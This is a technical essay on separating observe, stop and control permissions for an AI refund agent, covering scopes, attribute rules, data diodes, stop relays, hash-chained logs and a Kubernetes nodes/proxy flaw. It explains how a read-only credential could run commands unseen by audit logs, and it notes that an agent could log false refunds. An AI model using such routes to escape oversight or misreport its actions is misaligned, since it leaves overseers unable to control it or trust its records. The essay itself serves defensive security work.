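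The auditor asks for the log of recent activity. The Gateway authenticates the connection, checks that the auditor has the read scope this method requires, and returns the log. It would refuse a colleague who has only session read, even if the log covers conversations the colleague can open. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol ledger RPCs*, the log lists agent runs, tool actions and messages from the past 30 days, up to 100,000 records. If the refund agent took 10 actions a minute and each created one record, it would produce 14,400 records a day and fill the log in about a week. An auditor reviewing last month's decisions would then find most of the records gone, despite having the right permission.

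The shift operator then instructs the agent to offer a customer a replacement lamp. Sending a message requires the write scope, or the session write scope if the conversation is the sender's own. The auditor's attempt would fail this check. The operator's request passes, but the Gateway also checks whose conversation it is. A role can hide other people's conversations, open them for viewing, allow suggestions, or allow full participation. If the operator's role only allows viewing, the Gateway refuses the instruction in a colleague's conversation, even though the operator has the write scope.

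Finally, the operator types a chat command that would change the agent's configuration. The first check covers only the method, sending a chat message, which requires the write scope. The operator has that scope, so the message passes. The second check is based on what the command would do. Changing the configuration requires the admin scope, which the operator lacks, so the change fails.

Without that second check, anyone who could chat with the agent could also reconfigure it, however well OpenClaw protected its settings page. The design is weak because programmers have to remember the check for every command that needs one, and they missed one. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) records that until version 2026.3.24, a chat command let people with write access change who could message the agent, which should have required admin access.

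OpenClaw uses second checks elsewhere to prevent privilege escalation. Someone with the pairing scope can approve a colleague's new device, but only for scopes the approver already has. Otherwise, someone trusted to approve devices could approve their own second laptop as an administrator. The live event feed has its own filter. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, the Gateway withholds any type of event it does not recognize unless a developer has decided otherwise.

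### When someone's role changes

When an administrator assigns someone a new role in OpenClaw, the Gateway immediately closes that person's open connections, and the new role's permission ceiling applies when they reconnect. This is cruder than checking the role at every click, but it stops an operator whose role changes after a shift from using the old permissions through a dashboard left open.

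Runs that the Gateway has already accepted can normally finish after someone edits the role configuration, but the Gateway cancels them if the access grant behind them expires or is revoked. An organization that demotes someone on suspicion should therefore also check what that person left running.

Reusable tokens tied to a device rather than a person could also let someone bypass a role ceiling. Once an organization sets up roles, OpenClaw therefore stops issuing these tokens to people who log in with a verified identity. Access through a shared password works as before, and no role applies to it.

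### Rules about particular items

Roles and scopes define access in broad categories, so neither is well suited to a rule such as "managers may read conversations, except those about medical products". Attribute-based access control is well suited to such a rule because its rules refer to properties of the item or of the person asking.

LangSmith, a product for inspecting the runs of AI agents, adds such rules on top of its roles. LangChain's *Attribute-based access control* explains that administrators label projects with tags and then write policies that allow or deny a permission wherever the tags match. If R means that the person's role permits the request, A that an allow policy matches, and D that a deny policy matches, then

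access = (R or A) and not D.

A deny policy always takes precedence. An allow policy can grant access that the role does not, but it cannot remove access that the role already grants. If the shop wants each auditor to see only the conversations labeled for them, it first has to remove the general read permission from the auditors' role. Otherwise, the allow policy will have no effect, even though it looks correct.

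LangSmith also has separate permissions for seeing that a run took place, seeing its inputs, and seeing its outputs. A deny policy on the last two can hide the text of every conversation in projects tagged as containing personal data, while people can still see that the runs took place.

That policy fails if a project is left untagged, because no deny rule matches it and the role's broad permission leaves its conversations open. This can happen even to a careful policy writer, because LangSmith can create a project automatically when an agent starts sending records, and that route offers no way to add tags. LangChain advises creating the project beforehand. It also provides a variant of each condition that counts a missing tag as a match. In a deny policy, that variant blocks access to untagged projects until someone tags them, which is the safer default.

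Attribute rules can also stop people from approving their own refunds, a ban the access matrix could not express. A deny rule compares the approver's name with the name recorded on the refund. LangSmith can compare a label with the current user's ID, but only to decide who may read a trace. Redpanda, whose Agentic Data Plane is a platform for running AI agents, has policies that can allow only an item's creator to access it.

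### Permission for one task

Anyone who steals an account's credentials can use its standing permissions at any time, even when the owner isn't working. Temporary elevation gives a person or program wider permission for one task and then removes it.

Azure SRE Agent applies this division to the agent itself. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent normally works under its own service account, which a customer can set up mainly for diagnosis. When someone asks it to scale up an application, it tries the command, gets an authorization error, and requests permission to retry it with a person's credentials. Only an Administrator can approve the request, and Standard Users see it with the buttons disabled. The agent returns to its own account when the task is over.

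How much access an Administrator grants depends on what counts as a task. The agent reuses the borrowed credentials for every operation in a long investigation, so one approval can cover steps that nobody had thought of at the time. Frequent requests also risk approval fatigue.

The four methods need different people to look after them.

| Method | What it can express | Who maintains it | How it tends to fail |
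|---|---|---|---|
| Role | What a job permits | The administrator who assigns people to jobs | The role permits more than the job needs, or people keep it after changing jobs |
| Scope | What a credential may request | The product's developers, and whoever issues the credential | One label covers very different powers |
| Attribute-based rule | Which items, for which people, under which conditions | Policy writers, and everyone who labels items | A label is missing or wrong, or someone deletes a deny rule |
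| Temporary permission | What is allowed during one task | Whoever grants each request | The task is broader than the approver realizes, or approval becomes a habit |

Roles are the easiest to maintain, and a small team can check them by reading a list. Attribute rules are the most precise, but they depend on labels from people who may never have seen the policy. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* suggests roles for coarse grants and policies for decisions that need a condition or concern a specific item. On Redpanda's own platform, Admin is the only built-in role with any permissions over agents, so everyone else's access comes from policies. This avoids overly broad intermediate roles but requires more rules to be written and reviewed.

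### Who should hold the nine refund operations

The best choice for the refund shop is to combine a few roles with scopes that limit each device, one attribute rule for refunds, and temporary access for changing settings and permissions. Four of the 40 staff are operators, two of whom can also act as administrators. Six more people, mostly auditors, read conversations. The server rejects any action that the table does not grant.

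| Operation | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read status | All 40 staff | None |
| Stop | All 40 staff | One stop per account until an operator reviews it |
| Read conversations | Ten people, and the agent's service account | The agent sees only the conversation it is handling |
| Read settings | The same ten people, and the agent's service account | No screen shows passwords or tokens |
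| Resume | Four operators | The operator reads the observer's note and records a reason |
| Approve a refund | Four operators | Never a refund that the same person prompted |
| Send an instruction | Four operators | The server records the operator's name on any resulting refund |
| Change settings | Two administrators, for one change at a time | Another of the four confirms the exact change |
| Change permissions | Two administrators, for one change at a time | Another of the four confirms, and the auditors keep the log |

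Everyone can see the agent's status because it includes no customer's words and no refund limit, and because people who cannot see that the agent is misbehaving have no reason to stop it. Everyone can also stop the agent, so nobody has to find an operator first. Operators need to read conversations to judge refunds, and auditors need to read them to judge the agent's conduct. Both also need to see the settings, since an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke its instructions without knowing what they were. The other 30 staff do not need to see conversations or settings.

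Resume stays with the operators because it can undo an observer's stop. Operators also keep the powers to approve and instruct, although together these would let one person invent a refund and release it. Often only one operator is on duty and must be able to do both jobs, so the two powers are not split into separate roles, though that would be tidier. Instead, the attribute rule prevents operators from approving refunds they prompted. Those refunds wait for a colleague, and customers can usually tolerate the delay. The rule has to compare people rather than accounts, since an administrator may have two accounts.

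Permission to change settings is powerful but rarely needed, so nobody needs to hold it all day. If the two administrators make changes for half an hour a week in total, standing permission would leave that power available unnecessarily for the other 167.5 hours. A time limit alone does not help much, because a thief with an administrator's password can request the elevation. Requiring a second person's confirmation helps more. At the earlier, made-up risk of 2% per account per year, the chance that a thief takes over at least one of the two administrators' accounts is about 4%, while the chance that thieves take over an administrator's account and another of the four is about 0.2%. One convincing email that fools both people would remove most of that advantage, so the confirmation screen should show the exact change and the four should use hardware keys.

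Permission changes need the same treatment because, as Redpanda's *Roles and Permissions Reference* notes, letting someone write access policies amounts to giving them everything a policy can grant. If only one of the four is reachable at night, a settings change has to wait until morning, but the stop button still works.

Scopes narrow these roles further. The wall screen gets a token for reading status only, even when an operator logs in there. An observer's phone can read status and send stop commands. The server accepts approvals, instructions and changes only in a session that the operator opened with a hardware key.

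The shop would probably have to build part of this itself, because vendors tend to treat stopping an agent as a powerful action. Azure SRE Agent reserves it for Administrators. Redpanda uses a single permission for halting and releasing agents and separates it from editing, so someone who may edit an agent cannot release one that a colleague has halted. The shop could write a small program that holds this permission and gives staff only a stop button. That program's credential would need as much protection as an operator's.

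### What "read-only" can still do

A role's name doesn't reliably show whether its holder can only observe. In OpenClaw, users with either the full read scope or the narrower session read scope can change their own display name, picture and credit preference. Full read also lets them connect and disconnect their own GitHub account. Neither scope lets them edit anyone else's profile, which requires admin, or instruct the agent.

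These exceptions are reasonable, but an observer who takes an administrator's display name could leave a misleading note for the operator deciding whether to resume. The dashboard should therefore show a fixed account ID beside each name, and the server should compare IDs when it checks who prompted a refund.

The agent's own account in Azure is a more serious exception. A customer can give Azure SRE Agent the "Reader" permission level, which Microsoft recommends for read-only diagnostics, but the agent can still acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription. Although it must borrow someone's credentials to restart a server, it can close the alert that would have prompted a person to check the server.

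Read-only access can also reveal more than its holder needs. Redpanda has separate permissions for viewing an agent's configuration and reading its conversations, but its built-in "Read only" template grants both, along with access to the audit log. Giving all staff this template would remove that separation. Redpanda is more careful with one borderline operation, testing a connection to a model provider. The test accepts unsaved details, so it has its own permission and read-only users cannot run it.

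### A guardrail among colleagues

OpenClaw describes its scopes as a guardrail inside one trusted group, "not hostile multi-tenant isolation". They help colleagues stay within their jobs and prevent many accidents, but they are not meant to stop people who are trying to get around them.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares the powers of its tools. The Gateway can refuse a chat command that changes the configuration, but if the agent's tools can edit files, a person may be able to ask for a similar change in ordinary words. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) can also read every conversation on the Gateway. A role that hides a colleague's conversations on the screen would not necessarily stop the agent from summarizing them on request.

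Anyone with the read scope can also inspect diagnostic records of who ran what across the Gateway, even if their role hides other people's sessions. The records omit secrets and replace some identities with pseudonyms.

The refund shop's 40 staff work for one employer and mostly trust each other, which fits OpenClaw's assumptions, but someone who stole an account would be a hostile user with a colleague's login. That risk was the main reason for dividing permissions. Scopes still help, because a thief with a read token cannot simply press "Approve". They help less against a thief who looks for a command whose second check is missing, or who can send messages and persuades the agent to act. Where people cannot trust each other, OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways, run under separate operating-system users or on separate machines.

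## Separate channels, processes and hardware

Roles and scopes work only if a server checks every request correctly. A stronger approach is to give observers a system with no route to the controls, so that they cannot gain control even if an administrator sets a permission incorrectly. OpenClaw similarly advises people who distrust each other to run separate Gateways.

Power stations, waterworks and factories have long used this approach with operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a 2026 guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in six other countries, advises that monitoring and business systems should "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". The refund shop could achieve this in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

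| Design | What leaves the agent's side | What can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only copy | Every change to the dashboard's data | Requests for data, and whatever a shared machine allows |
| Separate installation | The same changes, over a network | Requests for data |
| Outward push | Only the records the shop decides to send | Acknowledgements and replies |
| Data diode | Only the records the shop decides to send | Nothing |

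### A read-only copy

In the first design, the shop runs a second program, the viewer, alongside its dashboard. The dashboard's database sends each change to a copy of itself, and the viewer displays that copy. The 36 observers log in to the viewer, while the four operators keep using the dashboard. The viewer has no code for approving a refund and no credential for the agent, so adding "approve" to an auditor's permissions in the viewer has no effect.

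An attacker who takes over the viewer can read everything in the copy and change what observers see. A false page showing that an agent is healthy could keep people from stopping the agent while it pays out thousands of dollars. A false page showing a crisis could persuade an operator to change a setting. None of the four designs prevents this, because the attacker reaches the controls by misleading a person. Operators should check the dashboard itself before they change anything based on an observer's report.

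The main weakness is anything the two programs share. If they run on the same machine, a thief who fully controls it can take the dashboard's credentials. The credential the viewer uses to fetch data may also allow writing, so the shop should give it one that can only read the copy.

A copy also lags behind the original. If the shop refreshes the copy every five minutes and the agent takes 10 actions a minute, the copy can be missing up to 50 actions. An observer watching it could then stop the agent 50 actions later than if they were watching a live screen.

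### Separate installations

The shop can move the viewer to another machine, under another cloud account, with its own logins and administrators. An attacker who takes over the viewer's machine then won't find credentials for the dashboard there. This protection disappears if one person administers both systems with the same password, or if both rely on one login service. The separation also means that the shop has two systems to patch and that nobody can repair the agent from the viewer.

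The viewer still needs data. If it collects that data by connecting to the agent's network, an attacker can use the connection to look for a flaw in the program that answers the viewer's requests.

### Pushing data outward

The third design reverses the connection, so a program on the agent's side connects to the viewer and sends it new records. A firewall refuses all connections from outside. NCSC recommends that every connection with an industrial network start from inside it. A plant can copy its historian, the database of past readings, into a buffer zone between the plant and office networks. Office staff then query the copy instead of the original.

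An outward connection still carries some traffic back. The connection usually runs over TCP, in which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and web protocols add a reply. An attacker on the viewing side controls this return traffic and could use it to exploit a flaw in the sending program. Developers may also put instructions in the reply, such as a new refund limit, which would turn the feed into a control channel. The sending program should accept acknowledgements and ignore everything else. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that organizations differ considerably in how they control outgoing traffic, and suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

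Observers can no longer request more data, so an auditor who wants a conversation that the shop never sent has to ask an operator for it. Remote repair needs its own route. For this, NCSC recommends a gateway in the buffer zone that relays and monitors the repairer's session.

The design also depends on the firewall, which is software. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, point out that an attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall could change its rules.

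### A one-way hardware link

A data diode is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten built one for about $70 from a fiber-optic splitter and two converters that turn network signals into light and back. Light travels from the sending converter to the receiving one, and no fiber runs the other way.

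An attacker who controls every program on the viewing side still cannot send the agent anything through a data diode, and an engineer cannot accidentally open a return path by changing the settings. NCSC explains that during an attack, a plant may be able to cut its other connections and keep the diode running, so people outside can still see what is happening.

A diode guarantees only that data flows one way. A compromised agent could still send data that exploits a flaw in the viewer, and customers' messages are just as exposed on the viewing side. Some organizations install a diode in each direction, with software on the protected side to manage a two-way exchange. The NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern". In the shop, this setup would again let a thief on the viewing side send data to software next to the agent.

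The sender also loses real acknowledgements, which many programs need in order to work. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, a 2021 paper on control systems for power grids, describes a proxy on the sending side that produces substitutes. These show only that the proxy received the data, so the sender's log would list every record as delivered even if the viewer had been switched off all night.

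Nobody can repair the agent through the diode either. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) warns that a diode cannot replace remote-access tools and that owners must plan maintenance on both sides of it. If the owner adds a separate connection for repairs, attackers can target that connection instead.

An outward push to a separate account is probably enough for the refund shop, because the worst outcome is losing money, and the shop can cap that loss through the payment company. A diode makes more sense where a false command could injure someone.

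### A one-way feed from the refund agent

If the shop installed a diode, it could detect missing messages with a method used by stock exchanges. Nasdaq's *MoldUDP64 Protocol Specification* describes a feed that sends market data to many listeners at once. Each packet carries the sequence number of its first message and a count of its messages. If a packet starts at message s and holds k messages, the next should start at e = s + k. If it starts at a higher number t, the t − e messages from e to t − 1 are missing.

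The sender also transmits a heartbeat, typically once a second, which gives the next sequence number but contains no messages. Suppose the refund agent produces one record every six seconds and the shop sends a heartbeat in each second without a record. The viewer raises an alarm after three seconds without a packet.

| Time | What arrives | What the viewer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Record 501 | The next record is 502 |
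| 10:00:01 to 10:00:05 | Five heartbeats, next number 502 | The agent has been quiet and nothing is missing |
| 10:00:06 | Nothing | Too early to tell |
| 10:00:07 to 10:00:11 | Five heartbeats, next number 503 | Record 502 is missing |
| 10:00:12 | Record 503 | The feed works, but the gap remains |
| 10:00:13 to 10:00:15 | Nothing | The feed has failed |

Without heartbeats, the silence at the end would look the same as a quiet agent. On Nasdaq's feed, a listener that missed record 502 would request it again from a separate server, but the shop's viewer cannot send requests. The viewer also cannot show whether the agent, the sending program or the link has failed, so someone on the agent's side has to check.

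When Story and den Besten sent data through their diode with netcat, a basic networking tool, only 93.89% of the transfers succeeded. In tests with their own program, 99.99% of the packet loss occurred because the receiving program was too slow. The shop can reduce this loss by having one part of the viewer receive packets while another writes them to disk.

The sender can also add repair data, which lets the receiver rebuild a block that arrives with a small part missing. *Performance and fiability parameters*, from the documentation for the diode program Lidi, gives a default of 6,000 bytes of repair data for every 60,000 bytes of content. If too much is missing, Lidi cannot restore the block and the whole session is lost. Story and den Besten found that losses often come in clusters, which makes it more likely that a block will lose too much to be rebuilt.

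The shop's records are small, so it could send each one twice, a minute apart to stop one cluster of losses from destroying both copies. Assuming, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of losing each transmission, the shop would lose about 144 of a day's 14,400 records by sending them once, and between one and two by sending them twice. If each heartbeat also carries the day's refund total, observers will see the right sum even when the record of a payment is missing.

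The heartbeat has to reflect the agent's condition. If the sending program generates it without checking the agent, it will continue after the agent freezes, so it should include the time when the agent last responded to a check. Sequence numbers reveal only records lost in transit, because an agent that numbers its own records could leave out an action and number the rest without a gap.

### The December 2025 guidance on industrial AI

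*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies the outward push to AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary guidance on December 3, 2025, with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

In the guidance's main example, the AI system is on the observing side. It reads data from a plant and predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and people decide what to do. The guidance tells owners to "encourage" designs that push data out for AI systems to use "without persistent access into the OT network", and elsewhere to "prefer" push-based or brokered designs that send out only the features or summaries required. For data that must reach business networks, it recommends "one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers" (intermediate stores whose traffic the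 owner can review), wording that allows a diode but does not require one.

The guidance advises owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", but does not ban it. If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it updates the control logic itself, problems can escalate before operators notice, so the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person. The guidance is firmer about large language models, and CISA writes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

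Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back to traditional automation or manual operation. Owners should set performance limits that trigger the fallback, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. Like Mitchell and colleagues, the guidance warns that people can lose the skill to take over. In the refund shop, the fallback is for staff to answer customers themselves, which works only if enough of them still know how.

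The agencies do not report tests of these measures. Their agreement is good evidence of what specialists consider sound practice, but it does not show how much risk the measures remove.

### A stop path that does not need the agent

A viewer with no route to the controls also has no stop button, although all 40 of the shop's staff are supposed to have one. The shop can provide a separate stop page that accepts only the stop command.

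Industrial safety systems offer a precedent. In a chemical plant, the process control system runs production, and a separate safety instrumented system protects against dangerous conditions. NIST describes the safety system as sensors, a logic unit and devices such as actuators that bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. It is often independent of the control system, so that a control system failure does not disable it. Engineers traditionally kept it off the control network, though some newer plants connect the two so that the safety system can pass information to the control system.

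In 2017, security researchers described malware that targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety systems. Dragos, an industrial security company, named it TRISIS. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Dragos found the attacked site's safety system connected to the operations network, against best practice, and the controller's key switch in "program" mode, the position for changing its configuration. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove and secure the key, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch was in program mode. It also warned against connecting laptops from other networks to the safety network, since a laptop can carry malware between networks that are not connected to each other.

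Emerson's *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* argues that connected safety systems can be as well protected as separate ones if the owner plans and maintains the protections. Emerson sells industrial control equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The 2017 case partly supports its view, because leaving a key in the wrong position is a maintenance failure. But a separate network would have made the controller much harder to reach regardless of the key's position, so separation is the safer default.

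In the refund shop, the stop button should block payments directly rather than rely on the agent to halt. The shop can place a small program, a relay, between the agent and the payment company, and give the relay the only credential the company accepts. When someone presses "Stop", the relay refuses new payments and lets any payment already under way finish. This works even if the agent has frozen or ignores instructions. The agent could still send customers misleading messages, so the relay should hold those too.

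The stop page should not share a machine, a login service or a network connection with the dashboard, because one outage could then disable both. The stop page can also send the relay a signal every ten seconds, with the relay holding payments after three missed signals. A cut cable then halts the agent instead of silently disabling the button, but ordinary network faults will also halt it. Two 15-minute faults a month would delay refunds for half an hour in total. The shop can tolerate that, but an insulin pump would need a different fallback.

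### Records the agent cannot change

If the agent's service account can edit the log, a thief who controls the agent can erase the evidence. The agent could also erase it by accident while trying to free disk space. The shop should therefore send records to a separate account where the agent's side can add entries but cannot change or delete them. For sensitive environments, NCSC suggests a diode to bring logs into an isolated monitoring network. CISA adds that logs should identify an AI system separately from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions.

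The log's own administrator could still alter it, but a chain of hashes makes this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the log stores

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ).

Changing record 502 changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating them all, so the shop should send the latest fingerprint to the auditors every evening. The auditors can then detect changes to anything recorded before it was sent, though each day's records remain unprotected until that evening.

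A chain cannot correct a record that was false from the start. For example, an agent could log a $40 refund but pay $400. The relay logs the actual payment, so its log is better evidence than the agent's. The payment company's statement provides a further check.

Outside auditors face the same problem on a larger scale, because the AI company they audit usually controls the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a data diode could continuously send auditors a small, agreed amount of information, for instance to confirm that a data center is still running an audited model. They could not send commands back through it.

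*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting recording devices on every data cable between an AI data center and the outside world. The devices would hash everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check them against the hashes. The design is intended for verifying possible international agreements, and its developers have not yet built a demonstration device.

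*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that, without strong precautions, someone could build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into such a device. Cankaya and colleagues try to reduce the need for trust by avoiding any processor that both sides would have to trust and by using passive fiber splitters, which copy the light in a cable without a processor.

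## How permission to look becomes permission to act

A monitoring tool on a computing cluster usually needs live data from the machines it watches, so its owner often can't put it behind a data diode. A permission check is then the only barrier between the tool and the controls. If the check has a design error, someone with permission to look may also be able to act, even if nobody has stolen an administrator's password or assigned the wrong role.

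The table lists four such errors, each with a documented case. Even when every cell in the access matrix is correct, the server can still allow a request it should refuse.

| Design error | Product | What went wrong | What someone could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server judges a request by its form | Kubernetes | It checked for permission to read, then ran a command | Control of containers on every machine within reach |
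| A component passes a request on with extra permission | OpenClaw | A read request reached an add-on with write permission | Some of an operator's powers |
| A second route lacks a check | OpenClaw | A chat command changed settings without checking for admin access | The power to decide who may message the agent |
| An observer or ordinary user can obtain a secret | Langfuse | The server sent a stored key to an address the user had chosen | The organization's key for an AI provider |

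### Judging a request by its form

Suppose the refund shop emails its operators a link for each large refund, and opening the link approves the payment. Browsers open links with a GET request, the type they use to fetch pages, and normally submit forms with a POST request. If the shop's server treats every GET as reading, an auditor who receives a forwarded email can release $900 with one click. The auditor's role correctly permits only reading, but the server determines which permission a request needs from its type instead of its effect.

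Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of machines, has the same problem on a larger scale. Many companies use it to train AI models or serve them to users. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs. On every machine, or node, a program called the kubelet starts and stops the containers and reports on them. People and tools normally reach the cluster through a central program, the API server.

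A Kubernetes permission pairs a verb with a resource. "Get" covers reading and "create" covers making something new. Running a command inside a container normally requires "create", so an administrator can usually recognize a read-only role by its verbs.

Administrators commonly grant monitoring tools "get" on "nodes/proxy", a catch-all resource for the kubelet's functions. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), the design document for the eventual fix, explains why. Monitoring tools used to get health reports and lists of running containers through a read-only connection that required no login. Kubernetes now disables that connection by default, so many tools switched to the kubelet's authenticated connection, where one resource covered both reading a health report and running any command in a container. Adding a login was sensible, but the switch left the tools with far more power than they needed.

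### What the kubelet checks

When a request arrives, the kubelet authenticates the account and then determines which permission to check. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* explains that the kubelet takes the verb from the type of web request, so GET becomes "get" and POST becomes "create". It takes the resource from the address. Metrics and a few other functions have their own resources, and everything else falls under nodes/proxy. The kubelet then checks with the API server whether the account is allowed to use that verb on that resource.

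Running a command interactively requires a two-way connection, because the user sends input while the container sends back output. One way to open such a connection is WebSocket, a web standard that requires every connection to begin with a GET. The kubelet therefore checks whether the account may "get" nodes/proxy. A monitoring account has that permission, so the kubelet opens the connection and runs the command without checking for "create". When a security researcher sent the same command as a POST, the kubelet did check for "create" and refused the request.

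The monitoring account's cell in the access matrix contains {get}, as the administrator intended, but the kubelet checks that cell for the wrong access right.

An account that holds only "get" can run commands because the kubelet infers the verb from the kind of request and has no separate resource for running commands. Correcting the verb would stop this. The researcher argued that adding a separate resource alone would only postpone the problem, since anyone with "get" on the new resource could still run commands. That seems too pessimistic, because existing monitoring accounts would not hold the new permission. But those accounts could run commands again if Kubernetes also accepted the old permission for compatibility.

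To misuse the permission, an attacker needs the monitoring account's credential and a network connection to a kubelet. Monitoring tools often run a copy on every node, so an attacker has many places to look for the credential. One stolen credential may work on every node the attacker can reach. Kubernetes calls the permission "effectively a node-level superuser capability". On a cluster that trains AI models, an attacker who can run commands in the containers could halt a training run, alter its data or copy the model.

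### Why the audit log misses the command

When someone runs a command through the API server, the server's audit log, if enabled, can record the account and the full command. A request sent directly to the kubelet bypasses the API server, so the log records only the kubelet's check of whether the account may "get" nodes/proxy. Ordinary monitoring triggers the same check, and the log entry does not show that a command followed.

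Direct requests also bypass admission control, the rules that can reject or alter a change before the cluster accepts it. Kubernetes warns that an attacker may be able to avoid both detection and prevention this way. An organization that relied on the audit log to catch misuse of its monitoring accounts would probably see nothing unusual.

The researcher also looked for the permission in Helm charts, the packages that install software on Kubernetes, and found 69 that mention it, including charts for monitoring products from Datadog, Grafana and Elastic. So the permission is common, but 69 is not a count of exposed clusters. Some of the charts grant the permission only if the customer turns on an option, and 11 come from one publisher, Loft.

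The search was also quick, and it could not cover roles that organizations write for themselves. An administrator who grants auditors "get" on every resource in the cluster also grants it on nodes/proxy, without naming it. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against such wildcard permissions, partly because they also cover any object type added later.

### Flaw or intended behavior?

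The researcher reported the problem to the Kubernetes security team on November 1, 2025. On January 23, 2026, the team closed the report, saying that the software was working as intended and that the problem would not receive a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. The researcher published the findings three days later.

The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky but objected to patching it. A patch would need a special rule in both the kubelet and the API server, requiring both "get" and "create" permissions to run commands. The team thought this would be fragile, poorly designed and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they would no longer need nodes/proxy.

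The researcher replied that Kubernetes had already fixed the same mistake elsewhere. *KEP-4006*, a plan for moving command connections to WebSocket, describes an "unintended security consequence" of the move. People with typical read-only roles could run commands in containers through the API server. Version 1.35 added a second check that requires "create" permission even if the connection begins with a GET. The check applies to the ordinary permissions for running commands in containers, but not to nodes/proxy.

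Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, had also called that earlier behavior expected. But its *Additional authorization to WebSocket stream* requested another check because customers assumed that running a command would require "create" permission. The later fix suggests that an official label of "expected" is weak evidence that a permission is safe.

The researcher also pointed out that the kubelet already assigns separate resources to particular functions, so a rule for running commands would follow an existing pattern. Less convincingly, the researcher argued that requests sent through the API server follow different rules from those sent directly to the kubelet, because in one test the API server refused a command that the kubelet accepted directly. But the refused request was a POST and the accepted one used WebSocket, which alone could explain the different results.

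The researcher has the better case for calling this a flaw. The behavior has the same cause under both permissions, so it is hard to call it intended for one and unintended for the other. The team is right that monitoring tools should not hold nodes/proxy at all, but a second check could have protected existing installations before every vendor changed its software. Kubernetes had also shown how to introduce such a check gradually. The one in version 1.35 is on by default, but administrators can switch it off temporarily while they correct their roles. Kubernetes plans to make it permanent in version 1.38.

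Two days after the researcher published, Kubernetes strengthened its documentation, which now says that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission" and advises administrators not to grant it. The documentation also recommends letting only trusted network addresses reach the kubelet, which helps while an organization waits for a vendor to update a tool.

### Narrower permissions in version 1.36

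Version 1.36, released in April 2026, made the narrower permissions a standard feature that administrators cannot switch off. They had been optional since version 1.32 and on by default since 1.33.

| What a tool wants from the kubelet | Narrow permission | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and statistics | nodes/metrics, nodes/stats | Existed before the repair |
| The node's own logs | nodes/log | Existed before the repair |
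| A list of the node's containers | nodes/pods | New |
| Health reports | nodes/healthz | New |
| The kubelet's settings | nodes/configz | New |
| Containers' logs | None | Still requires nodes/proxy |
| Running commands in containers | None | Still requires nodes/proxy |

The new Kubernetes feature mainly helps tools that read metrics and also list containers or check the kubelet's health. The announcement uses a tool that reads metrics as its example, but according to KEP-2862, the permission for metrics already existed, so a tool that read only metrics could have given up nodes/proxy earlier.

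A tool that requests a container's logs directly from the kubelet still needs nodes/proxy, because the narrow log permission covers only the node's own logs. It can avoid this by fetching the logs through the API server, which has a separate permission for reading them.

Kubernetes deliberately kept the different ways of running commands together under the nodes/proxy permission. KEP-2862 argues that an attacker who can already run commands one way gains nothing from a second. This is sensible, but a tool that really needs to run commands must still be granted everything nodes/proxy allows.

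### Why the old permission stays dangerous

Upgrading to version 1.36 does not take nodes/proxy away from any account that holds it, and the old permission keeps working. When an account asks for a list of containers, the kubelet first checks for the narrow permission. If the account lacks it, the kubelet checks for nodes/proxy. An account may therefore list containers if it has

nodes/pods or nodes/proxy.

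This fallback keeps existing monitoring tools running after an upgrade. It also means that adding nodes/pods to an account does not reduce the account's power if nodes/proxy stays in place. The tool works and the role now includes the recommended permission, but the account can still run commands until an administrator removes nodes/proxy.

Everything keeps working under the old nodes/proxy permission, so no error message reminds anyone to replace it with a narrower one. Saltzer and Schroeder favored designs whose mistakes lead to complaints, which a forgotten nodes/proxy permission does not. The Kubernetes project expects some organizations to use automated policies that flag or reject the old permission when a narrower one exists. The project may eventually discourage using the old permission for monitoring altogether, but has not set a date.

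Removing the nodes/proxy permission too early can cut off the monitoring tool, because an older kubelet may not support the narrower permissions that replace it. This should rarely happen in a cluster whose API server runs version 1.36. Kubernetes supports kubelets up to three versions older than the API server, so the oldest supported kubelet is version 1.33, which has the narrower checks on by default. An administrator of such a cluster can replace nodes/proxy now, unless someone turned off those checks on the older nodes or a tool still needs a function that has no narrower permission.

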